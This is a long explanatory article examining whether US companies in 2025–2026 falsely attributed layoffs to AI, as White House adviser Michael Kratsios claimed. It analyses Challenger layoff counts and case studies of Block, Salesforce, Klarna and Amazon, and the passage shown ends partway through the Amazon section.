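# Michael Kratsios's claim that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway

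## What Kratsios said and what his claim means

Since 2025, large US employers have often named artificial intelligence as a reason for cutting jobs, and observers disagree about whether to believe them. The explanation is plausible because AI can now do part of the work that office staff used to do. But companies also cut jobs when sales disappoint, when borrowing becomes more expensive, or when they have hired more people than they turn out to need, as many technology companies did between 2020 and 2022. Executives may be more comfortable talking about AI than about any of these reasons.

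In the summer of 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, said on a podcast that many companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because that explanation "plays better in the press". Others had already expressed similar doubts, but news outlets in several countries repeated his short remark within days. It raises two questions that evidence can at least partly answer: to what extent AI causes the layoffs that employers attribute to it, and why employers give that reason.

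### The exchange on *Moonshots*

The podcast was *Moonshots*, hosted by Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize contests for technical breakthroughs. Business Insider reported the exchange, and other outlets picked up the story on August 6, 2026. The fullest retelling is ifeng's *特朗普科技顾问直言：企业把AI当裁员挡箭牌 这听起来好听* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider article. In that account, Kratsios said he thought many companies now like to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because this sounds better in media coverage. Diamandis added that a company's shares rise if it earns more revenue with fewer people. Kratsios agreed, and also said he was very optimistic about AI's long-term effect on employment.

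The English phrase about the press appears in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Trump Adviser Says Companies 'Blame' AI for Layoffs* (2026). Reports differ on how many companies Kratsios meant. In ifeng's version of the remark, he spoke of many, but the same article opens with "some". IBTimes UK wrote that some companies "may" be doing this. Walla's *הבית הלבן מאשים* (2026), an Israeli report from August 10, also said "some". It attributed the share-price point to Kratsios, though Diamandis had raised it. Its headline went well beyond what Kratsios said, claiming that the White House accuses companies and that the layoffs have no connection with AI at all.

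Kratsios gives no figure, study or company name in any of these reports. The 17 companies in ifeng's article, including Uber, Snap and Block, come from Business Insider's own list of employers that have cited AI in layoff decisions. Layoffs also seem to have been a side issue in the conversation. Diamandis's newsletter about the talk, Metatrends' *HYPER-EXPONENTIAL BREAKTHROUGHS*, covers robotic laboratories, five-year research grants and prizes for scientists, but does not mention layoffs. So the remark is best read as an opinion a senior official volunteered in passing, and nothing suggests that his office had studied the question.

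Kratsios nonetheless oversees national policy on science and technology, including AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. He does so as Assistant to the President and thirteenth director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), according to *Michael Kratsios*, a profile by the Milken Institute, an economic think tank. Shortly before the podcast he had published *Science: A New Golden Age*, which the White House presented in *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) as the first full rethinking of American research policy in over 80 years. His answers to a Senate Commerce Committee questionnaire list his earlier posts. He worked at OSTP from 2017, became Chief Technology Officer of the United States in 2019, and was also acting head of research and engineering at the Defense Department for part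 of 2020 and 2021. From 2021 to 2025 he was a managing director of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI systems.

In an earlier interview with the Milken Institute (2026), held in May, he said that emerging technologies would drive economic growth and be "the places where Americans are going to be working". This and the long-run optimism he expressed to Diamandis are forecasts about new jobs. Neither supports his claim about present layoffs, because both could prove right even if AI were causing every layoff that companies now attribute to it. A technology can destroy jobs this year and create others over the following decade.

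### Three claims in one sentence

Kratsios makes three claims in one sentence, about what caused the layoffs, why companies blame AI and how often this happens. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

The claim about cause is that companies would have made the layoffs without AI. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without AI, so an investigator has to infer it from evidence such as whether the company was shrinking before it adopted AI, whether similar companies without AI cut as deeply, and whether the people who left did work that AI can do. The answer is also rarely a plain yes or no. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs but would have cut 600 without AI, the claim is true of only 600 of those cuts. Timing complicates the answer further, because a company may cut jobs in 2026 that it would otherwise have cut in 2028.

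The claim about motive is that companies blame AI because people receive that explanation better than the alternatives. Kratsios had the press in mind and Diamandis had investors, but a story that pleases shareholders can anger employees and customers. There is direct evidence that at least one company chose its words with an audience in mind, but it partly distanced itself from the AI explanation, which is awkward for Kratsios's claim. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026), published two weeks after his remark made the news, reported that the online marketplace Etsy had deliberately told people that its layoffs were "not a reduction because we're replacing people", while adding that the spread of AI called for different skills. A spokesperson explained that leaders had to be specific to avoid looking like "just one of the many".

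Kratsios could also be right about a company's motive for crediting AI but wrong about the cause of its layoffs. This would happen if the company really had handed work to software and also liked how modern that sounded. He would be right only about the cause if executives sincerely credited AI for savings that came from dropping a failed product, since they would be mistaken about their own company rather than trying to mislead the press.

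The claim about frequency is the hardest of the three to test as it stands, because "many" could mean many of the companies that cite AI or many of all the companies that lay people off, and these are very different numbers. Ten companies would be enough to justify the word in conversation, but they would be little evidence about the rest. This claim also matters most for policy, since a handful of misleading announcements would not change the overall picture of the labor market.

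People who make these claims together usually call the practice "AI washing". In the debate on layoffs, the term means blaming AI for a layoff that has another cause, though it can also mean exaggerating how much AI a product contains. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the term at a summit in India in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", and Kratsios used very similar words six months later. Altman also said that he did not know the percentage and that AI was really displacing some workers. Kratsios did not mention such workers, but his remark allows for them because he said "many" rather than "all".

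Others had gone further than Altman. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for cuts he blamed on overhiring during the pandemic. He said at least 25% of the staff at essentially every large company was surplus. Jason Droege, who runs Kratsios's former employer, said in April that companies were "washing the layoffs" and using AI to explain ordinary "right-sizing", according to Semafor's *Scale’s CEO says AI-related layoffs are often theater* (2026). By August, the argument was already common among people who build AI or invest in it.

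### Four ways AI can be related to a layoff

Whether a company would have made a layoff anyway depends on what AI had to do with it, and there are at least four possibilities. Marlow, an invented company, sells billing software and employs 4,000 people, 700 of them in customer support. It announces that it will cut 400 jobs, and its chief executive says that AI is the reason. Any of the following could have led to that announcement.

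*Replacement.* A year ago Marlow installed an AI system that now settles most customers' questions without help. This leaves 400 of its 700 support staff without enough to do, and Marlow dismisses them. Without AI, Marlow would still need those people to answer questions, so it would not have made these cuts. Most people imagine a case like this when they hear that someone lost a job to AI.

*Anticipation.* Marlow has bought the same system but has not got it working. Its managers expect it to take over most of the questions within a year, and they dismiss the 400 now. Without that expectation they would have kept everyone, so AI is the reason for the layoffs even though it is not yet doing the work. If the managers are wrong, customers will wait longer for answers and Marlow will start hiring again. A bad forecast is easily confused with an excuse, because in both cases no AI is doing the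 work of the people who left.

*Funding.* Marlow decides to build AI features into its product and commits $60 million a year to computing power and specialist engineers. To keep total spending level, it cuts 400 jobs in sales, marketing and administration that cost about $150,000 a year each. No AI does the work these people did, and Marlow does not expect that any will.

*Label.* Marlow hired 400 more people in 2021 than it turned out to need. Growth has slowed and the board wants lower costs. The company uses some AI, but AI played no part in the decision to lay people off. The chief executive cites AI because it sounds better than admitting to a hiring mistake.

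Kratsios's phrase fits only the case in which AI is just a label for the layoffs, because Marlow would then have cut the 400 jobs even without AI. If Marlow cut the jobs because AI had replaced the workers, or because it expected AI to do so, it would have had no reason to cut them without AI.

The funding history is the one people argue about. Some will say that Marlow's chief executive told the truth, because AI was one cause of the layoffs. Without the $60 million bill, there would be no budget gap and the 400 people would stay. But a listener who hears "AI" will assume that software now does the work, which is false. A critic can add that Marlow chose to spend the money. Without AI, the same managers might have bought a competitor instead and cut the same departments to pay for it. If so, Marlow would have made the layoffs anyway, and the funding history starts to look like a label.

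Outsiders can rarely tell which side is right about a particular company, because they rarely know what its managers would otherwise have done with the money. But by the plain meaning of Kratsios's words, a layoff that pays for AI is not one the company would have made anyway, unless there is reason to think another project would have taken AI's place. Calling such layoffs AI washing stretches the term. Critics can fairly object when a company lets people think AI has taken over the jobs instead of saying that it is moving money to AI.

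Executives' statements are often too vague to show which of these histories is the true one. Fortune (2025) found that technology companies' layoff emails often alluded to AI. It quoted one in which Carl Eschenbach, then chief executive of the business software company Workday, told employees that "companies everywhere are reimagining how work gets done". Marlow could have written the same sentence in any of its four histories.

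Real layoffs also mix these causes. Marlow might have 100 support workers whose questions the AI system now answers and 300 surplus staff from overhiring in 2021, and dismiss all 400 at once, citing AI. A tally of companies' stated reasons would then count 400 jobs lost to AI, while a skeptic who knew about the overhiring might count none.

Even when AI is only an excuse for a layoff, it may affect when or whether the layoff happens. If Andreessen is right that large companies have been overstaffed by a quarter or more since the pandemic, they evidently put up with it for years. Something must have stopped them from cutting earlier, perhaps the embarrassment of a mass layoff with no respectable reason. Once AI supplies such a reason, a company may go ahead with a cut that it would otherwise have put off again. The layoff then comes sooner because of AI, even though AI has not taken over any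 of the work. The better the excuse, the more likely it is that some layoffs would not have happened without it.

### What other officials had said

Other members of the administration had played down AI's part in job losses before Kratsios did, but they made different claims. Two of them spoke mostly about the future. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, dismissed apocalyptic predictions of job loss because AI models still needed heavy prompting and people had to check their output (Fortune, 2025). His argument was about the models of mid-2025, and it weakens as models need less supervision. On September 17 Jacob Helberg, another White House adviser, told a conference in Washington that fears of mass job losses were overhyped. According to Axios' *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers* (2025), he compared AI with the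 computer revolution and said that people might be displaced but that other opportunities would emerge. He did not say that companies were giving false reasons for layoffs.

Sacks came much closer to Kratsios's point in December 2025, when he responded to the monthly count of announced job cuts by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the reasons that employers give. LatestLY, an Indian news site, reported that Sacks put AI's share of all layoffs at 4.7% and thought even this "probably inflated since it is self-reported". He said that "CEOs would rather put the blame on AI than their own poor performance." A tally of what employers say can't be more reliable than the employers, but it could also be too low, because a company that fears headlines about machines taking jobs can leave AI out of its announcement. Sacks assumed that companies are more inclined to blame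 AI than to hide its role, and that assumption needs evidence.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy, made the most sweeping statement. He told CNBC that there was "no sign in the data that AI is costing anybody their job", as TechRadar's *There’s no sign in the data that AI is costing anybody* reported. Market Briefs, a newsletter for investors, dates the remark to May 11, 2026. Taken literally, it goes well beyond Kratsios's claim, which was about many companies and so allowed that others might be telling the truth. But Hassett was describing the data, and the American workforce is so large that AI could replace tens of thousands of people without visibly changing national figures. He could therefore be right about the data even if some of the companies that cite AI are right about their own layoffs.

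Six months earlier, in November 2025, he had sounded less sure that AI wasn't affecting the labor market. He said that it might be bringing a "quiet time" because companies saw less need to hire people straight out of college, as Market Realist's *Trump's top advisor says AI could be causing 'quiet time'* (2025) reported. Both statements can be true, because a company can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. But AI could be hurting workers in ways that an argument about layoffs doesn't cover.

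### The administration's interest

All four officials served an administration that wants the United States to develop AI quickly and with little regulation. On the podcast All-In in 2026, Sacks recalled that Trump had declared that the country was in an AI race it had to win. Sacks worried that public pessimism and heavy regulation could cause the country to lose. Kratsios, also on the show, criticized the patchwork of state laws on AI. According to KION, a California television station, Trump was trying in 2025 to pass a bill that then included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulations.

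Layoffs threaten that program. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, described public anger over AI-linked layoffs spreading in June 2026, yard signs against data centers in the Philadelphia suburbs, and politicians looking for remedies such as government stakes in AI companies. If voters came to think most of these layoffs had other causes, the pressure to slow AI down would ease. Kratsios also worked in the industry, at Scale AI, which lobbied the federal government while he was there on subjects including "job creation with AI technology". Its lobbying spending rose from $340,000 in 2021 to $1.17 million in 2022, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of careers like his.

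Kratsios's claim serves some interests of the administration and the AI industry but works against others. If companies would have made these cuts without AI, the cause may be a weak economy, which no administration likes to advertise. A company that sells AI gains when customers believe its product can replace staff, but it loses when the public believes the same thing and demands new laws.

The administration's stake in the claim is not evidence that it is false, and people without that stake have reached similar conclusions. Inskeep (2026), in *Computer scientist on why he believes mass layoffs due to AI*, interviewed Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University for NPR in June, and Kapoor also considered AI a "convenient excuse". The stake does affect how far to take Kratsios's word for it. He showed no figures that people could judge regardless of his motives, so the case for his claim has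 to come from elsewhere, beginning with what companies have said about why they cut jobs.

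## How many layoffs companies blame on AI

Sacks cited the best-known record of the reasons US employers give for layoffs, a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which companies hire to help dismissed staff find new jobs. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 announced job cuts, about 21% of all the cuts the firm counted, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Kratsios doubts this explanation, and the count's meaning also depends on what Challenger includes and how it assigns the reasons.

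### How Challenger builds its count

Each month Challenger adds up the job cuts that US-based companies, government bodies and non-profits have announced. According to a guide to economic indicators from CME Group (2026), a futures exchange operator, the count is based on state labor departments' data on mass layoffs. Challenger seems to use companies' own statements too, since its report for November 2026 mentions a Procter & Gamble plan that runs to 2030.

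An announced job cut may not lead to a dismissal for years, or at all. Some of the jobs are vacant, and CME Group warns that a company may never carry out its plan if its circumstances change. Challenger notes that some of the people affected will take early retirement or other offers to leave. The count also misses jobs that a company cuts in small batches over a long period, according to the definition CME Group published.

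Challenger then sorts the cuts by the reasons employers gave. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026) divides the 2025 cuts into 28 categories, from the closing of a store, unit or department (191,480 cuts) to natural disasters (935). AI has had its own category since 2023. Another category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", had 20,219 cuts in 2025, and counting them under AI would have raised that year's AI total by 37%. Employers gave no reason for 21,918 cuts.

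Companies often give several reasons for a layoff, and the report gives no rule for counting the jobs in that case. Challenger can't be entering the same job under two reasons, because the 28 lines add up to exactly 1,206,374, the total number of cuts for the year. It might choose one main reason for each announcement or divide the jobs among several. Suppose Marlow, the invented software company, announces 400 cuts and blames both AI and slow growth. Challenger could put all 400 under AI, all 400 under market conditions, or 200 under each, and the total would be the same.

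The AI line also covers more than jobs that software has taken over. When the count was still tiny, Fortune (2024) reported that it included jobs companies had cut to free up money for hiring people with AI experience. CBS News quoted Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying of the April 2026 cuts that AI was replacing "the money for those roles" whether or not it was replacing the jobs. So the line mixes at least two of Marlow's four histories, replacement and funding. It will also include the other two, anticipation and label, whenever an employer says "AI", because the firm does not investigate the cause.

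### The figures since 2023

Employers rarely cited AI at first. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 71,825 job cuts to AI from 2023 through 2025, with fewer than 17,000 in the first two years combined and 54,836 in 2025. The 2026 total had passed the full-year 2025 figure by May, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Drives Highest Job Cuts in Technology Sector Since August 2024* (2026). It reached 101,743 in June, according to the *Challenger Report* (2026), and 112,713 in July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). By the end of November, the total since 2023 was 214,218.

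| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–April 2026 | 49,135 | 300,749 | 16% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

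Employers blamed AI for 8,688 of the 140,156 job cuts they announced from August to October, or about 6%. In October alone, they blamed it for 1,265 of 43,994, or 3%. The three-month figures are the eleven-month totals minus the cuts in November and those through July. For cuts attributed to AI, that is 142,393 − 20,992 − 112,713 = 8,688, and for all cuts it is 692,510 − 75,321 − 477,033 = 140,156.

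### Why the share swings so much

The swings from 40% to 6% to 28% within seven months have more to do with which employers happened to announce layoffs, and when, than with changes in AI's ability to do office work. The monthly figures also swung widely in 2025. Employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI that October, more than half of the cuts they attributed to AI all year, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason*. The figure fell to 6,280 in November and 142 in December.

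Much of the 2026 lull in AI-attributed cuts probably came from the technology industry, which accounts for more cuts than any other and was the main industry citing AI earlier in the year. Technology companies announced about 23,000 cuts a month in the first half of 2026 and about 8,000 a month from July to October, a fall of 65%. Average monthly AI-attributed cuts fell by a similar 71%, possibly because the industry most inclined to cite AI was cutting fewer jobs. Some executives may also have become warier of blaming AI, since Axios reported in August that chief executives were changing how they talked about AI and layoffs. The totals can't separate the two effects.

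November's rebound may be largely due to Procter & Gamble, a consumer-products company based in Ohio. The company had just announced a plan to eliminate between 20% and 30% of its product-supply jobs by the end of the decade, and AI was one of the reasons it gave. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put November's cuts in consumer products at 16,807, the most since at least 2012, and those in Ohio at 15,790, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. The jump in Ohio's figure is the basis for a guess that about 14,000 of the month's AI-attributed cuts were Procter & Gamble's. If so, excluding them would lower AI's share of November's cuts from 28% to 11%, or some 7,000 of 61,000. One multi-year plan, with AI as only one of several reasons, could therefore more than double the share for a month.

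Other large announcements can have a similar effect. The Irish Times (2026) reported in August that Oracle had cut 21,000 jobs during the year because of increased investment in AI. If Challenger had counted all of them as AI cuts by the end of July, Oracle would account for almost a fifth of the 112,713 cuts in that category. The real share may be smaller, since some of those jobs may have been outside the United States.

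AI's share of layoffs also depends on how many jobs employers cut for other reasons. *July layoffs drop to lowest level in 2 years, Challenger says* (Revell, 2026) reported that AI was the most common reason for job cuts in July 2026, for the fifth month in a row, accounting for 33% of them. But that was only 10,970 cuts, in a month with very few layoffs overall. In October 2025, employers attributed nearly three times as many cuts to AI (31,039), but these made up only 20% of that month's total. Comparisons between neighboring months can be even more misleading. The headline of *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026) announced a sixteenfold surge in AI layoffs in November, which is correct arithmetic but mostly reflects how few there had been in October.

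Annual totals smooth out some of this variation. They also make it easier to see a change in November, when AI as an explanation for layoffs began to spread beyond technology. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts that month, a record for the industry, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its own. One month is not enough to show that other insurers will follow.

### More blame for AI, fewer cuts overall

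Job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% in the first eleven months of 2026, while all announced cuts fell by 41%. A technology that was destroying jobs on a large scale should push the total up, but the fall isn't strong support for Kratsios because most of the unusual cuts in 2025 were in government. Employers attributed 293,753 of that year's cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's program for shrinking the federal government. A fairer comparison leaves out government employers and uses 2024 as the baseline instead of 2025.

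| January–November | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 722,566 | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Government | 38,161 | 308,091 | 23,794 |
| All other employers | 684,405 | 862,730 | 668,716 |
| Attributed to AI | under 17,000 | 54,694 | 142,393 |

Employers outside government announced about 2% fewer job cuts in 2026 than in the same months of 2024, but they blamed AI for at least 125,000 more cuts. Either AI caused more cuts while cuts for other reasons fell by roughly the same amount, or employers now blame AI for cuts they would once have explained differently.

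A skeptic will find the second possibility more natural because it needs no coincidence. Other lines of Challenger's table give it some support. Employers cited market and economic conditions for 82,115 cuts in the first half of 2026, a much slower pace than the previous year's 253,206. The pace would slow like this if companies had started to say "AI" where they used to say "the economy", but it would also slow if business conditions had become milder. Layoffs for other reasons also might not have stayed at their 2024 level. The comparison therefore fits Kratsios's claim about cause but doesn't establish it. It does count against the idea that AI has set off a general wave of layoffs among large employers, because there was no such wave in 2026.

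### Two other counts

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Challenger's total of 214,218 also starts in May 2023 but includes November 2026. Without that month it is 193,226, so Goldman's count is about 15,000, or 8%, higher.

Different rulings on borderline cases could easily explain a gap of that size. The 20,219 cuts that Challenger filed in 2025 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" would more than close it, as would treating announcements that give several reasons differently. The two totals are close, which is some assurance that neither contains a large error in adding up what companies said, but it is not evidence that the companies were right, because both counts rely on employers' own explanations.

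Business Insider's list of 17 employers can't be compared directly with the other two totals, because it counts companies and they count jobs. An employer that cuts 100 jobs counts the same on the list as one that cuts 10,000. The list is also probably incomplete, since The Irish Times wrote of "dozens of large employers" that had attributed mass layoffs to AI in three years.

Kratsios spoke of "many companies", so testing his claim would take a complete list of the employers that cite AI and a judgment on each one's honesty. Challenger's totals can't replace that because they count job cuts. If five very large companies blamed AI falsely and fifty small ones did so truthfully, most of the job cuts attributed to AI would be misattributed, although most of the companies had told the truth.

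### How small the count is beside all layoffs

Most people who lose their jobs in the United States do so without any public announcement. Fortune (2026), describing a report by the research firm Oxford Economics, compared the cuts attributed to AI with total job losses of at least 1.5 million a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official estimate of these losses, which it calls layoffs and discharges. The bureau surveys employers of all sizes and counts people fired for poor performance and seasonal workers whose jobs ended.

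In November 2026, employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts, equal to 1.4% of the monthly rate of 1.5 million job losses. The figure was 2.6% in May, when AI-attributed cuts reached a record 38,579, and less than 0.1% in October, when there were 1,265. A longer period gives a better comparison because companies spread announced cuts over months or years. From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, equal to less than 1% of the 16.5 million or more job losses that the monthly rate implies for those eleven months.

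The 4.7% that Sacks gave in December 2025 as AI's share of layoffs was its share of the cuts counted in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), 54,694 of 1,170,821. AI's share of all layoffs was far lower. In November 2026, Challenger's whole count, for all reasons, was about 5% of a normal month's job losses, so its 28% for AI shouldn't be applied to the rest of the economy. Large employers whose announcements make news differ from restaurants and building firms in how much office work they could hand to AI and in how carefully they prepare their explanations.

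Employers publicly blamed AI for less than 1% of layoffs, but AI may cause a larger share because employers don't announce every layoff. For example, a small accounting firm that lets two bookkeepers go after buying new software usually won't make that public.

### Errors in both directions

In February 2024 Andy Challenger told Fortune that his firm's figure of about 4,600 AI layoffs was "certainly undercounting" the true number, because a company that mentioned AI could expect headlines for a month. Most, he said, "would rather go under the radar". By November 2025 CPA Practice Advisor described companies as warming up to AI as an explanation. If so, the count has risen steeply since 2024 partly because companies are more willing to cite AI, and the number of layoffs that AI caused may have risen more slowly.

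An employer that still wants to avoid publicity about AI's role in a layoff can attribute it to restructuring or cost-cutting. Those two vague categories accounted for 215,003 job cuts in 2025, almost four times as many as were attributed to AI. It is unknown how many of the 215,003 involved AI, but if about a quarter did, counting them would double that year's AI figure.

A small formula shows how the two errors combine. Let *R* be the number of announced cuts that AI really caused, *s* the share of those for which the employer says so, and *F* the number that employers wrongly blame on AI. The published count is then *sR* + *F*, and the real number is

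*R* = (count − *F*) / *s*.

Challenger's figures can't show how many layoffs AI caused, because they fit very different assumptions equally well. In one invented scenario, a third of the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in 2026 had nothing to do with it, but employers admit AI's role in only half of the cases where it was the cause. AI would then have caused about 190,000 cuts, even though Kratsios would be right about 47,000 of the announced ones. In a second invented scenario, 60% of the attributions are false and employers admit AI's role in 90% of the cases where it was the cause, which brings the real number down to about 63,000.

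These counts show that large US employers now often give AI as a reason for cutting jobs, far more often than in 2024, and that employers outside technology have started to do so too. Whether the reason is true depends on *F* and *s*, which can't be estimated from more months of the same counts. Estimating them takes evidence about particular employers, such as what their AI systems could do at the time of the layoffs and who did the work afterwards.

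## What happened at companies that blamed AI

AI's role in job cuts differed across five well-known employers. Block, Salesforce and Klarna said publicly that AI let them manage with fewer people, though Klarna later partly changed course. Amazon's chief executive predicted that AI would shrink the office workforce, then denied that it was behind the cuts he made. Procter & Gamble has a plan that runs to 2030. Explanations as direct as Block's are unusual. Arab Times' *AI gold rush turns into pink slips at major companies* (2026), an Associated Press review of recent layoffs, noted that companies rarely give AI as the only reason and that most still point to restructuring or the economy.

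### Block

On February 26, 2026, Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and chief executive, gave the reason in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*: "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company." He wrote that a much smaller team, using tools Block was building, could do more and do it better, and he expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Block had grown in 2025, when its gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of what it sells) rose 17% to $10.36 billion.

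Within days, Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described a deep cynicism about such explanations. Skeptics could point to Block's history. The company had grown from a few thousand employees in 2019 to 13,000 by late 2023. Dorsey admitted at the time that this growth "has far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", according to *Twitter Co-Founder Jack Dorsey Said Repeat Layoffs Would Hurt Trust* (Lacy J, 2026). Block then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026) in The Block, a cryptocurrency news site unrelated to the company. Dorsey told staff in March 2025 that he was not trying to replace them with AI.

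Those two rounds give a rough idea of what Block might have done without AI. At about 1,000 jobs a year, it would have needed four years to cut 4,000. Three weeks before the letter, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that Block was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews, with up to 10% of the workforce at risk. This newer plan is probably not a better guide than the earlier rounds, because Dorsey may already have been planning the larger cut by then.

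*Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) covers a later podcast interview in which Dorsey explained his reasoning. He said that over the holidays at the end of 2025, he and other executives tried the latest AI models and found them much stronger than before. They then asked how few people Block would need to keep its services running, how few to satisfy its regulators, and how few to meet its growth targets while rebuilding the company around AI. They went from exploring the idea to carrying it out within three weeks.

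Unless Dorsey invented this account, it is hard to believe that AI was only an excuse for the layoffs. But the exercise would have exposed surplus staff of every kind, including employees Block had never needed. The total of 4,000 layoffs does not separate them from employees whose work AI could now do.

The evidence about Block's software engineers is better than the evidence about its other employees. The company began developing an AI agent called goose in early 2024. Its chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, said in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) that developer productivity had risen 40% per engineer since September. She also said that a risk model that used to take a full quarter to build now took a fraction of that time.

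After the layoff, Block published more figures in the shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026). By mid-April, the average engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live code as in January. Part of that increase could come from the layoff, because the average rises when fewer engineers share the same work. If Block had dismissed 40% of its engineers and the total number of changes had stayed level, the average would have risen to about 1.7 times the January figure. With the same cut, a figure of 2.5 would mean that the total grew by half. An AI tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes, with a person only giving final approval. Incidents after code changes had become much rarer, which Block put down partly to AI and partly to a wider effort to improve reliability.

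So AI was doing real programming work at Block by April, but that falls far short of showing that it had taken over the work of 4,000 people, many of whom were not programmers. The number of code changes is also a poor measure of useful work, since ten small changes may be less useful than one large one.

Dorsey said that he had kept some extra staff in case of mistakes, and that the company did make some. Few reversals are known. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) counted about four people in the first weeks, one of whom had been laid off because of a clerical error. On November 4, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their roles, in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. It did not say how many. According to Lacy J, relaying a Business Insider report, the internal message referred to "using better tools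 to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI. That wording suggests replacement more strongly than Dorsey's February letter did, but a count of stated reasons for layoffs could easily miss it.

The need to pay for AI is a weaker explanation for Block's February cuts. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reported heavy investment in AI tools, but Block made an operating profit of $1.71 billion in 2025 and was spending more on share buybacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Block also dismissed people in AI jobs, which would be odd if the aim was to free up money for AI.

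The best description of Block's layoff is that the company had overhired and was also cutting in anticipation of better AI. It had working AI tools, expected them to improve quickly, and cut to the size it thought it would need. We can be fairly confident that AI made the layoff larger than it would otherwise have been in 2026. How much larger is a guess, though Block's earlier rounds of layoffs suggest it might have cut about 1,000 of the 4,000 jobs that year anyway.

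### Customer service at Salesforce and Klarna

The replacement of workers by AI is easier to check in customer service, because a company can count the questions that software resolves without a person. Salesforce, which sells sales and customer management software, uses its own AI system, Agentforce, to answer questions on its help site. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people.

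News reports often described Salesforce's 4,000 job cuts as layoffs, but the company said that its support staff had fewer cases to handle, and that it had stopped filling vacancies among support engineers and moved hundreds of people into other work, such as sales. AI may therefore have removed most of the 4,000 jobs while causing far fewer than 4,000 dismissals.

Overhiring is a less obvious explanation at Salesforce than at Block. Salesforce had already announced in January 2023 that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, and Benioff admitted then that it had hired too many people. Some surplus staff may have remained, but the 2025 cuts were in a department where AI was demonstrably answering customers, so replacement by AI is the best fit. The main reason for caution is that Salesforce sells Agentforce to other companies, which gives it a motive to exaggerate how many people the system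 can replace, whether or not it is also hiding an embarrassing layoff.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made a similar claim in February 2024, when it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Those agents mostly worked for outside contractors, so the 700 were not Klarna layoffs. Klarna's own workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely because it stopped hiring and did not replace people who left. Its best-known mass layoff, of about 10% of staff, came in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

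In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that the quality of its service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the AI assistant and went on using it for most inquiries, though critics took the new hiring as proof that the AI had failed. Klarna had replaced people in routine conversations but overestimated how many other conversations the assistant could handle, so customers with unusual problems got worse service. None of this shows that AI had been a pretext.

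### Amazon and the cost of AI

Amazon's explanation for its layoffs changed several times. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. In October Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told staff that the company needed fewer layers of management and called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and gave the company's culture as the reason. When Amazon announced 16,000 more job cuts in January 2026, it again cited layers of management and bureaucracy.

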